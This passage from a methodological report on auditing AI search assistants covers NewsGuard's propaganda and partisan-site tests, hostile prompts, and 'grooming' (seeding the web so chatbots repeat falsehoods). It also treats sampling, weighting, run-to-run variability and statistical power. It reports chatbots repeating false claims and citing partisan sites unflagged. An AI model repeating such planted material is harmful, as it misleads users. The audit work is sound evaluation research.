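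Alyukov and colleagues also treat the pattern as evidence against "grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will repeat them. They argue that a groomed chatbot would cite Pravda sites on all kinds of topics. This argument is less convincing, because data voids and manipulation can work together. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes that earlier research found hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material on every subject rather than concentrating on obscure ones. But a network that publishes on every subject will also fill the obscure ones, and researchers can't infer its owners' intentions from the citations.

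Auditors should record how much reliable coverage each claim had on the day of the test. Counting the established news sites and fact-checkers on the first page of a conventional search for the claim would give a rough but usable measure.

### The case for hostile prompts

In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its prompts by arguing that some people ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and that propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories in bulk. This is a good reason to test hostile prompts, since polite questions can't show whether an assistant's safeguards work against someone trying to get round them.

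An equal average of the three wordings counts propagandists as a third of the people asking. If hostile prompts were instead 1% of all prompts about these claims, the overall rate would fall from 34% to about 17% or 24%, depending on how one reads the figure that Deutsche Welle published.

NewsGuard has since changed its practice. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), it put ten pro-China false claims to 11 chatbots and based the headline rates on neutral and leading prompts alone. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The Mandarin figure matches the one from March 2025, but the two are not directly comparable. NewsGuard tested the same ten products and added DeepSeek, but the earlier figure includes hostile prompts and concerns Russian claims.

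The age of the claims also matters. A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal repeat of two of NewsGuard's Pravda prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard says it tests claims in the month when they are spreading, and that later repeats differ because debunks have since appeared. That explanation is plausible for a claim from February 2025, but it applies less well to the whole Pravda audit, whose 15 claims had circulated at various times since April 2022.

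NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these results. Four days after the Pravda report, NewsGuard (2025) announced a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence operations. The company keeps its database of false claims proprietary and published only some of the Pravda prompts, though it says it gives researchers prompts and examples on request. An auditor without such an interest could settle much of the argument by publishing every prompt and answer.

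### Propaganda and local lookalikes in 2026

In a newer test, published on 30 August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NewsGuard researchers wrote the questions from false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. According to Abu-Fadel, the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%).

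These two rates use different definitions of failure. A search page failed only if its relevant links contained only false information, so a page with one accurate article among several false ones would pass. To pass, a chatbot had to challenge the narrative itself. The chatbots therefore did better on what looks like the harder test, although a reader who opens only the first link might get false information from a search engine more than 15% of the time.

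The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, but the search engines displayed only 62 summaries. Google displayed summaries for all but three questions, and most were correct. Bing displayed them for fewer than half, and most failed. The questions for which Bing displayed summaries may have been unusually hard, so a fair comparison would use only the questions for which both engines displayed one.

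Google objected that the queries were "rare", much as OpenAI had called the excerpt test atypical. This objection is weaker against a comparison of products on the same questions than against an estimate of how often users see propaganda. One of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed a famous thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot spotted the false premise. The shelling probably attracted more reliable coverage than most of Lin and Blachez's claims about Taiwan, which may help explain why chatbots did so much better in NPR's test than in NewsGuard's own audit a month earlier.

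For its next audit, on the US midterm elections, NewsGuard built prompts around 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. It published the results in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site. NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings of sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

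The audit is good evidence that these sites can reach chatbot answers without a warning, but weak evidence about what voters see. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts as writing that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points". Estimating how often this happens would require testing the questions that voters ask. Prompts built around the sites' own subjects probably lead to those sites more often than a typical election question would.

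The sample had six sites from each side, but left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often than the right-leaning ones during the period, so the gap doesn't prove that the chatbots favoured one side.

Another election test, by the Washington Post, ranked the assistants differently from NewsGuard's audit. In NewsGuard's audit, 17 of ChatGPT's 24 answers cited a partisan site, compared with 13 of Copilot's 24. The Post counted citations to the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%, according to the Post's result as quoted by Werdmuller (2026) in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. Chance could explain ChatGPT's higher count in NewsGuard's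 audit. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to call either assistant more vulnerable in general, because each test covered particular sites and questions.

### Records of real use

Records of real conversations give different results. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from Search Arena, a public website where people ask two AI search models a question, compare the answers and can vote for one. In these conversations, held between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google cited 83,533 websites a total of 366,087 times. Only 9% of the citations went to news sites, and the models rarely cited news sites of low credibility.

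Search Arena's users asked about whatever interested them, while NewsGuard asked only about subjects on which falsehoods were circulating. An assistant can cite unreliable sites rarely overall but often on those subjects, so the Search Arena findings do not contradict the false-claim tests.

Yang's finding also depends on which sites had ratings. The ratings date from 2023 and cover 80.8% of the news citations. A site that started later would count as unrated, and a site missing from the separate list of news outlets would not count as news. This method is therefore most likely to miss new propaganda sites and sites that imitate local news outlets.

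People who visit a website to compare AI models are probably more interested in the technology than most users, and "AI models and technology" was one of the ten topics Yang identified. They may also ask different questions when they know they are judging models against each other. The data contain no conversations with Copilot, Claude or Grok. The responses Strauss and colleagues studied came from the same platform and share these limits, although their logs also list the pages each model visited but did not cite.

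Donated chat histories come closer to ordinary use, because people wrote the questions for their own purposes in the consumer product. They also preserve follow-up questions, which most question sets leave out. Amani and colleagues used donated conversations to count the searches behind each prompt. But donors choose to take part, and they can delete a conversation about an illness or a divorce before donating the rest. People who use an assistant without logging in may have no history to donate.

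### Where to get the questions

An auditor needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw questions. The common sources have different gaps.

| Source | Main advantage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Real wording, with frequencies | Questions that people put only to assistants |
| Real conversations | Real wording and follow-ups | People who don't use the platform or donate their chats |
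| Keyword tools | Cheap, current evidence of popularity | Rare searches and the full question behind a phrase |
| Model-written questions | Any number, on any topic | Evidence that anyone asks them |
| Researchers' own questions | Control over topic and wording | Whatever the researchers didn't think of |

Companies rarely share their search logs, but a publisher can use searches on its own site, much as the EBU drew on broadcasters' audiences. Anyone can use keyword tools such as Google Trends, but these favour subjects that are suddenly popular, which helps explain why so many of Xu and colleagues' climate searches were about the weather.

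Questions written by researchers can be narrower than they look. Minici and colleagues took about half of their topics from a list of controversial issues and inserted every topic into the same sentence, "Give me the latest online news about {topic}." A separate instruction told the models to list ten English-language articles. Using a single template makes the models easy to compare, and the researchers also tested versions that described the reader's age, sex, wealth and politics. But every version was a request for a list of articles, so the results might not hold for someone who asks why a tariff rose or whether a candidate is telling the truth.

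A language model can write thousands of questions in an hour, but they may be longer, tidier and better informed than the questions people type. An auditor could reduce this problem by giving the model real questions to vary, then asking raters to tell the new ones from the originals. If the model comes from a company whose assistant is being audited, its phrasing might also suit that assistant.

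Real questions about news go out of date. A question asked in March about the Ellery ferry is of little use in November. To preserve how people ask, the auditor can keep the question's form and replace the event, so that "why did the ferry stop" becomes "why did the school close". The auditor should write the rule for choosing replacement events before looking at any answers, because a choice made afterwards could favour events on which assistants fail.

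### Weighting the results

Lin and Blachez's English results show how the mix of topics affects the overall rate. The chatbots repeated false claims 15% of the time when the claims concerned the West and 33% when they concerned Taiwan. NewsGuard used five claims of each kind, so the overall rate was 24%. If the rate for each topic had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 19% with eight claims about the West and two about Taiwan, and 29% with two about the West and eight about Taiwan.

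To choose the mix on better grounds, an auditor can divide the questions into groups, called strata, and weight each group by its share of what people ask:

1. Name the population, such as the news questions that residents of Ellery ask in November 2026.
2. Divide it into strata whose results are likely to differ, for example by topic or by amount of reliable coverage.
3. Estimate each stratum's share of the population from a survey, logs or donated conversations.
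4. Draw questions at random within each stratum, taking extra ones from small strata that matter.
5. Calculate the rate in each stratum, multiply it by that stratum's share and add the results.

If $W_h$ is the share of stratum *h* in the population and $p_h$ is its rate, the weighted rate is

$$p = \sum_h W_h\,p_h$$

Suppose an auditor asks two assistants 100 questions about local news and 100 about national news, then counts the answers with a broken link. Islanders mostly ask about local news and mainlanders about national news.

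| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Share of islanders' questions | Share of mainlanders' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 20% | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| National news | 20% | 10% | 30% | 90% |

A's rate is 20% for both groups. B's is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31% for islanders and 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13% for mainlanders. So, based on the same 400 answers, A is better for islanders and B is better for mainlanders. Without weights, B's rate would be 25%, which is too low for islanders and too high for mainlanders.

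A rate therefore describes only the population from which the auditor drew the questions. NewsGuard's 34% describes prompts about 15 false claims, a third of them hostile. Readers can easily miss this qualification. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in a later NewsGuard audit, the share of false information "in responses to prompts on news topics" had risen from 18% to 35%. The article also explains that every prompt came from a database of false claims, but a reader who sees only the percentage could think that a third of all chatbot news is false.

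A weighted total can also hide a serious problem in a small stratum. Minici and colleagues estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of chatbot queries are requests for news. If 20% of answers about news had a broken link, compared with 5% of all other answers, the weighted rate for all queries would be between 5.2% and 5.8%, barely above the rate for non-news answers. It is better to publish results for each stratum separately, as Forum AI did for election questions in a test of four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers to those questions contained a factual error.

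The shares are estimates too, so the auditor should recalculate the total with other plausible values. In the ferry example, A and B tie when a third of the questions are about local news. An auditor who knows only that the local share is between 20% and 50% can't tell which assistant is better overall. Large weights on a few questions also make the total less precise, so the audit may need more questions. If the question set contains nothing about local news, changing the weights can't show how the assistants perform on it.

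## Asking the same question many times

Even with well-chosen questions, an audit's results depend partly on chance. In the earlier ferry example, only one of three runs cited the Ellery Courier, so an auditor who asked once would probably have recorded the paper as absent.

### Why identical requests return different sources

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a small difference at this stage can grow. One different word in a search query can bring back different pages, and the model then writes the rest of its answer from those pages.

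Suppose that after "Ellery ferry" the model gives "suspended" a probability of 50%, "cancelled" 30% and "inspection" 20%. Two runs pick the same word with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so 62% of pairs of runs send different queries even though nothing else has changed. A search for "Ellery ferry suspended" might lead to the operator's notice, and one for "Ellery ferry inspection" to the national site's report about the cracks.

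Programmers can often reduce this randomness through an API by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token every time. The assistant's answers can still vary because, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out, a temperature of zero fixes neither the search index nor what the search retrieves from it. *DR Tulu* (2025), a study of AI research agents, found that repeating the same query after a short interval returned noticeably different results.

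Other causes lie inside the company's systems. The company may send two identical requests to different models, or to different versions of one model. According to Hydari and Iqbal, even the mix of requests that a server handles at the same moment can slightly change the probabilities. The company may also be testing a change on some of its users, as Google did during the search-engine audits. If it assigns each browser to one version of the product, an auditor who repeats a question in the same browser will see only that version and can miss the test. An auditor who uses fresh sessions will see a mixture of versions.

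### Looking for the cause from outside

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had unusually good data for separating these causes. They put each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Changes on the web probably explain little of the variation, since a set of 50 runs usually took less than ten minutes and answers collected further apart were no less similar. Visible switching between models probably explains little of it either, since 19,996 of the 20,000 ChatGPT records carried the same model label, although one label could cover several versions.

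Changes in search queries explain part of the variation between answers. ChatGPT used a single query throughout in only 2 of its 400 sets of runs, compared with 298 for Perplexity, and on both products answers from the same query were more alike. But Perplexity's lists still varied slightly more than ChatGPT's, so queries can't explain all of the variation. Among ChatGPT answers from the same query, the average similarity of the lists rose only from 0.77 to 0.82 when the answers also cited the same websites. The remaining differences could come from different pages on those websites, pages that the model read but didn't cite, or randomness in how the model chooses words. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the effects of retrieval, writing, routing, company experiments and the commercial service that collected the answers.

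Researchers who control the input can test whether retrieval adds variation. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find and organize material, scores barely changed over three runs when the models received fixed material, but changed more when the agents had to search for it. This is good evidence that retrieval adds variation, but the set-up is unlike a consumer product.

Reddit Answers, the AI search tool on the discussion site Reddit, is one of the few deployed products whose run-to-run variation outsiders have been able to trace. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions to it three times each, with about five hours between rounds. They adapted the questions from posts in ten large and ten small communities. The median overlap between the posts that two runs retrieved was 0.60 for questions from large communities and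 0.43 for those from small ones.

For the large communities, when two runs retrieved exactly the same posts, their text was almost identical 90% of the time. When the posts differed, the text was almost identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that nearly all the variation comes from retrieval. The same pattern would appear if Reddit sometimes stored an answer and served it again. That would fit the odd split in the results, where 42% of pairs had identical sources and the rest had a median overlap of only 0.26. Checking whether the matching answers are identical character for character would help to distinguish the two explanations.

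Although the sources changed, the answers stayed close in meaning. Repeated answers had a median similarity of 0.91 for large communities and 0.89 for small ones, compared with 0.33 for different questions from the same large community. However, similarity scores like these can be high even when answers differ on an important detail. For example, an answer that promises the ferry "within three weeks" would probably score high against one that says "after at least three weeks."

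### How much the source lists change

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) provide the most direct comparison of variation within a day and between days for the general assistants in *Don't Measure Once*. They put 32 German questions about phone and internet plans, property sales, running shoes and laptops to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. They asked daily from 24 January to 20 March 2026, then up to ten times in a row. Source lists from the same 24 hours overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43 on average, depending on the topic, and those from consecutive days by 0.34 to 0.42. Since an extra day seemed to make no difference, they attribute most of the instability to chance within the assistants.

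For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.35 from one day to the next means that about 48% of the sources are new, not roughly 65% as Schulte and colleagues describe it. The overlap is the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists. Two lists of ten sources with five in common therefore score 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list is the same.

The two sets of figures also seem to treat answers without citations differently. The same-day comparison leaves them out, while the daily comparison apparently keeps them and scores a pair as 0 if only one answer has citations. Under the same rule, the overlap within a day would probably be lower than the overlap between days. That is still not evidence that a day's delay adds instability, but it suggests that the two collections differed in some other way.

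The rule for handling answers without citations matters most for ChatGPT, which cited nothing in 57.8% of the same-day runs. When both answers had citations, their average overlap was 0.23. The table shows roughly what the average would be under three rules. The middle column assumes that every question has the same chance of getting an answer with citations on each run. The last column assumes that the question alone determines whether the answer has citations.

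| Rule for answers without citations | Citations appear at random | The question decides |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Score 0 if one answer has none, and skip the pair if neither has any | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Score 0 if one answer has none, and 1 if neither has any | 0.38 | 0.68 |

ChatGPT could therefore look almost completely unstable or fairly consistent on the same answers, depending on the rule. The first rule suits an audit of which sources an assistant picks once it cites any. The second also counts it as instability when an assistant cites sources in some answers but not in others, which may matter more to a reader.

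Sielinski had ChatGPT write 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) and asked Gemini, SearchGPT and Perplexity all of them daily for nine days in February 2026. In March he repeated the running-gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours. He also saved the cited pages. Most of them had not changed between days, so edits to the pages can't explain why the citations changed.

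In the running-gear example, one batch of answers was not enough to show that Tom's Guide, with a 9.5% citation share, really led Runner's World, with 6.0%. Over 25 batches of the same questions in March, Tom's Guide was SearchGPT's most-cited site, with a share between about 9.4% and 12.5%, so its lead on those 200 questions was probably real. But the wide intervals around the original figures also reflect the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions does not reduce that uncertainty, and another 200 questions about running gear might favour Runner's World.

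An interval from one day can also be too narrow, because resampling that day's answers cannot show whether the day itself was unusual. On the first day, National Geographic had 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. Its share then fell almost to zero, and it averaged 0.5% over the nine days.

Conventional search results also vary, but less than those of AI search. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 100 queries twice at the same moment. The average overlap between the pages returned was 0.78 for Google's ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash through its API. They also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, agreement for AI Overviews fell from 0.69 for identical queries to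 0.49 for edited ones. It fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary results, and from 0.52 to 0.50 for Gemini, where it was already low. An auditor who tidies up the wording of a real question may therefore change which sources are returned.

### Why the figures disagree

| Study | Questions | What the overlap counts | Time between runs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues | 32 consumer questions in German | Cited sources, leaving out answers with none | Up to 24 hours | ChatGPT 0.23, Perplexity 0.28, AI Mode 0.32, Gemini 0.51 |
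| Sielinski | 600 consumer questions written by a model | Websites | 1 to 8 days | Gemini 0.29–0.31, SearchGPT 0.33–0.40, Perplexity 0.50 (medians) |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 117 real questions about products | Websites | About 2 hours | ChatGPT 0.26, Gemini 0.30, AI Overviews 0.46 |
| Grossman and colleagues | 100 queries of many kinds | Pages | None | Gemini API 0.46, AI Overviews 0.66 |

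The table does not support a ranking of the assistants. Gemini is the most stable assistant in the first row and the least stable in the second, while Perplexity moves almost as far in the other direction. The studies probably measured different things under the same names. In Sielinski's study, Gemini gave a median of 36 to 40 citations per answer, while the Gemini website in the product audit showed a median of three websites when it showed any. The questions also differed in language and subject. The difference in timing is unlikely to explain the results, since it would have to affect the two products in opposite ways.

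Overlap depends on what is counted, even within a single study. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's overlap was 26% for websites but 18% for individual pages. Counting an answer's recommendations instead of its sources can also change the result. In Schulte and colleagues' daily data, the brands named in the answers overlapped by 0.45 to 0.59, more than the sources did. In the product audit, ChatGPT's recommended products overlapped by only 18%, partly because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.

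Two of these studies come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Julius Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied the daily data. startup.ch's *Aurora Intelligence* describes it as a company, led by Schulte and his brother, that helps clients become visible in AI search. Sielinski is chief data scientist at IQRush (2026), which sells measurements of AI visibility. Both companies benefit if customers believe that one measurement isn't enough. The university teams behind the other studies also found substantial variation, so the general finding doesn't depend on these two. Specific advice, such as the seven or eight runs per question that Schulte and colleagues recommend, calls for more caution.

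### Some questions are much less stable than others

An average also hides large differences between questions. In the German data, some questions had an overlap above 0.8 and others below 0.2. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues calculated a stability score for each set of 50 runs. They found that differences between questions accounted for 69% of the variation in these scores, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%.

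It is hard to predict which questions will be unstable. Everything the researchers recorded about a question, including its topic, language, origin and wording, explained only about a fifth of the differences in stability. Questions with objective answers were more stable than matters of taste. Questions the researchers wrote were more stable than real ones from users' conversations, so an auditor who relies on invented questions may underestimate how much answers vary in ordinary use.

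These scores describe the items in the answers, such as board games or folk sports, not the sources. Sources probably follow the same pattern, given the range in the German data, but 32 questions are too few to estimate how much of the variation is between questions.

### Unstable lists and wrong answers

Overlap can be low even when an assistant chooses good sources. Suppose five pages equally support the claim that inspectors found cracks in the ferry's hull, and the assistant cites two of them at random each time. Two answers will cite the same pair 10% of the time, share one page 60% of the time and share none 30% of the time. The average overlap is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.30, about what several of the studies found, even though every citation supports the claim.

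Consistent answers can also be wrong. An assistant might cite the operator's notice in all 50 runs and misreport it as "within three weeks" every time. Its overlap would be a perfect 1, and every reader would get the same error. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity never mentioned it and gave the same three other sports each time. All three assistants were consistent on this point, but their consistency doesn't show which answered best, because the question has more than three good answers.

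Instability matters more to publishers, because an assistant that rotates among five good pages sends each only part of the possible traffic. It also complicates disputes between an auditor and a company, because the original answer may have been bad even if the company reruns the question and gets a good one. A saved copy of the original answer shows that the fault occurred, but the auditor needs repeated runs to tell whether it appears in one answer out of 50 or 40 out of 50.

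## Calculating how many questions and repetitions an audit needs

Because answers vary from run to run, an auditor may want to ask each question several times. But each repetition takes time and money that could be spent on a new question. With a budget of 600 answers, the auditor could ask 600 questions once, 200 questions three times or 60 questions ten times. These designs differ greatly in how precisely they estimate an error rate.

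### More questions or more runs?

Suppose the target quantity is the share of answers with a sourcing fault. Each question has its own probability of getting a faulty answer, perhaps 5% for when the Ellery ferry stopped and 80% for who will pay for the repair. The audit's result therefore depends partly on which questions the auditor drew and partly on how each run turned out. The variance of the estimate follows in four steps:

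1. If question *i* has probability $p_i$ of a faulty answer, the average of *R* runs varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$.
2. Call the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all questions the within-question variance, $\sigma_w^2$. Call the variance of the $p_i$ themselves the between-question variance, $\sigma_b^2$.
3. The average for one randomly drawn question then has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R$.
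4. Averaging over *Q* independently drawn questions divides this by *Q*.

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{QR}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

For an overall failure rate *p*, the variance between questions and the variance within them add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when the rate is 30%. Suppose 60% of this (0.126) is between questions and 40% (0.084) is within them. If the auditor asked each of 100 such questions twice, about 22 would fail both times, 61 would pass both times and 17 would fail once and pass once.

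| Design | Between-question part | Within-question part | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions once | 0.00021 | 0.00014 | 1.9 points | ±3.7 |
| 200 questions three times | 0.00063 | 0.00014 | 2.8 points | ±5.4 |
| 60 questions ten times | 0.00210 | 0.00014 | 4.7 points | ±9.3 |

The within-question part is the same in every row because every design has 600 answers. Only adding questions reduces the between-question part. With 60 questions, even unlimited repetition could not bring the standard error below 4.6 points.

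The 60% is an assumption, but tests of language models give some idea of what is realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. Differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because four in five problems came out the same way all five times.

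*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that divided the same budget among new questions, new wordings and repetitions.

Neither test involved web search, and Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes answers more repeatable. An AI search assistant probably varies more between runs, so repetition may help more than these figures suggest. An auditor needs a pilot study to find out.

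### When repetition is worth the cost

The pilot needs more than one run per question, because a single run can't separate the two variances. With two runs, auditors can estimate the within-question variance as half the share of questions that fail once and pass once. In the example, 17 of 100 questions do so, which gives 0.085. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.21 leaves 0.125 between questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per question.

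Repetition is also useful when the auditor cares only about the questions on the list, such as the 60 that a health agency receives most often. Variation between questions then no longer adds to the standard error, because the auditor isn't estimating results for a wider population of questions. Ten runs of each question give a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 4.7. A dispute over one answer also calls for repetition, since only repeated runs can show how often the fault occurs.

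Cost can justify repetition too. If a new question costs $c_q$ to prepare and each run costs $c_r$ to collect and score, *Q* questions cost $Q(c_q + Rc_r)$. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives the best number of runs:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_q}{c_r}}$$

Suppose a question costs $12 to write and research, and a run costs $2. With the variances above, the best number of runs per question is √(0.667 × 6) = 2. The table shows what a budget of $4,800 buys.

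| Runs per question | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 300 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 218 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 150 | 3.0 points |

A number of runs close to the best one works almost as well, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. If journalists spend two hours checking each answer, a run costs more than a question, and the auditor should ask each question once. If a judge model scores answers for ten cents each and a question costs $10, the formula gives about eight runs per question.

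Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting a model's temperature to zero to avoid repeating questions, which an auditor who uses an API might consider. A question that fails 40% of the time at the normal setting might never fail at zero, while one that fails 60% of the time might always fail. The variation within questions disappears, but the variation between them grows. In Miller's example, the between-question variance triples, so one run per question is no more precise than before. The auditor would also be studying a setting that ordinary users don't have.

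### Telling two assistants apart

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If two assistants have true error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent answers needed from each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the assistants are equally good, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

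| True rates | Answers needed per assistant |
|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 120 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 |
| 30% and 28% | 8,100 |

An audit with 200 answers per assistant has only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 25%. The observed gap has to reach almost 9 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true 5-point gap by more than half.

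Giving both assistants the same questions helps, because a hard question tends to raise both error rates and part of its effect cancels out in the difference. How much cancels depends on *r*, the correlation between the two assistants' probabilities of failure across questions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{\sigma_{bA}^2 + \sigma_{bB}^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{bA}\sigma_{bB}}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2}{QR}$$

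The next table shows how many questions per assistant are needed to distinguish 30% from 25% with 80% power, assuming 60% of each assistant's variance lies between questions.

| Runs per question | Different questions | Same questions, *r* = 0.5 | Same questions, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 870 | 650 |
| 3 | 920 | 540 | 320 |
| 10 | 800 | 425 | 200 |

Repetition is more useful in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because once the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out, much of the remaining variation is between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that this run-to-run variation usually exceeded the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when their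 answers were not paired by problem. Pairing the answers reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's conclusion that repetition helps is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that it adds little, because they estimated different things. Neither study provides a value of *r* for sourcing faults. Two assistants may both struggle with an obscure event, but whether one displays links at all may have little to do with whether the other does. The pilot should therefore include every assistant the auditor plans to compare.

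The auditor also has to allow for failed requests. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues received responses to 88% of their runs. At that rate, an auditor who needs 540 usable questions should start with about 615.

### No failures in 100 answers

If none of 100 independent answers contains a fabricated link, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%. This is because the probability of no failures at a rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. For any sample size with no failures, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers. The usual standard error formula is unsuitable here because it gives zero, which would mean that the auditor is certain there are no fabricated links.

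The bound is weaker if the 100 answers come from 20 questions each asked five times. If repeated runs of a question always gave the same result, the auditor would have only 20 independent observations, and the bound would be 14%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a rare fault, such as one that affects 1% of answers, the auditor needs 299 independent answers.

### Answers that come in groups

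Repeated runs are one kind of group within which results tend to be alike. Answers about the same publisher, event or topic can form groups too. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size *m*, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In the example of 200 questions asked three times, ρ is 0.6 and the design effect is 2.2, so the 600 answers are worth about 273 independent ones.

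The effect varies widely between tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without grouping. Allowing for groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of maths problems translated into several languages.

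In the excerpt test published by CJR, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts, or 67%. If the results were independent, the margin of error would be ±6.5 points. But ten excerpts came from each of 20 publishers, and an assistant that can't find one article from a publisher may have trouble with that publisher's other articles, so results from the same publisher may be correlated. The correlations in this table are assumptions.

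| Assumed correlation within a publisher | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±6.5 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | ±7.8 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | ±10.9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | ±15.3 points |

CJR published its data, so anyone can measure the correlation instead of assuming it. The wider margins treat the 20 publishers as a random sample of similar ones, although the researchers chose them deliberately. For a statement about these 20 publishers alone, the differences between them don't count as sampling error, so the margin is ±6.5 points or slightly less.

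### Two comparisons from the EBU study

In the EBU study, journalists found significant sourcing issues in 104 of Copilot's 675 answers (15.4%) and 101 of Perplexity's 681 (14.8%). Even if every answer is independent, the 95% interval for this 0.6 percentage point difference runs from −3.2 to 4.4, so the study gives no reason to rank one assistant above the other.

ChatGPT's rate was 23.6% (160 of 678), 8.2 points higher than Copilot's. If the answers were independent, the interval for this difference would run from 4.0 to 12.4 points, enough to conclude that ChatGPT's rate was higher. But each assistant's answers came from only 30 questions, each asked by up to 23 teams, so even a small correlation among answers to the same question would widen the interval considerably. Both assistants received the same questions, though, which makes the comparison more precise. The next table shows the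 interval under assumed correlations.

| Assumed correlation within a question | Ignoring that the questions were the same | Using it, with an assumed *r* of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
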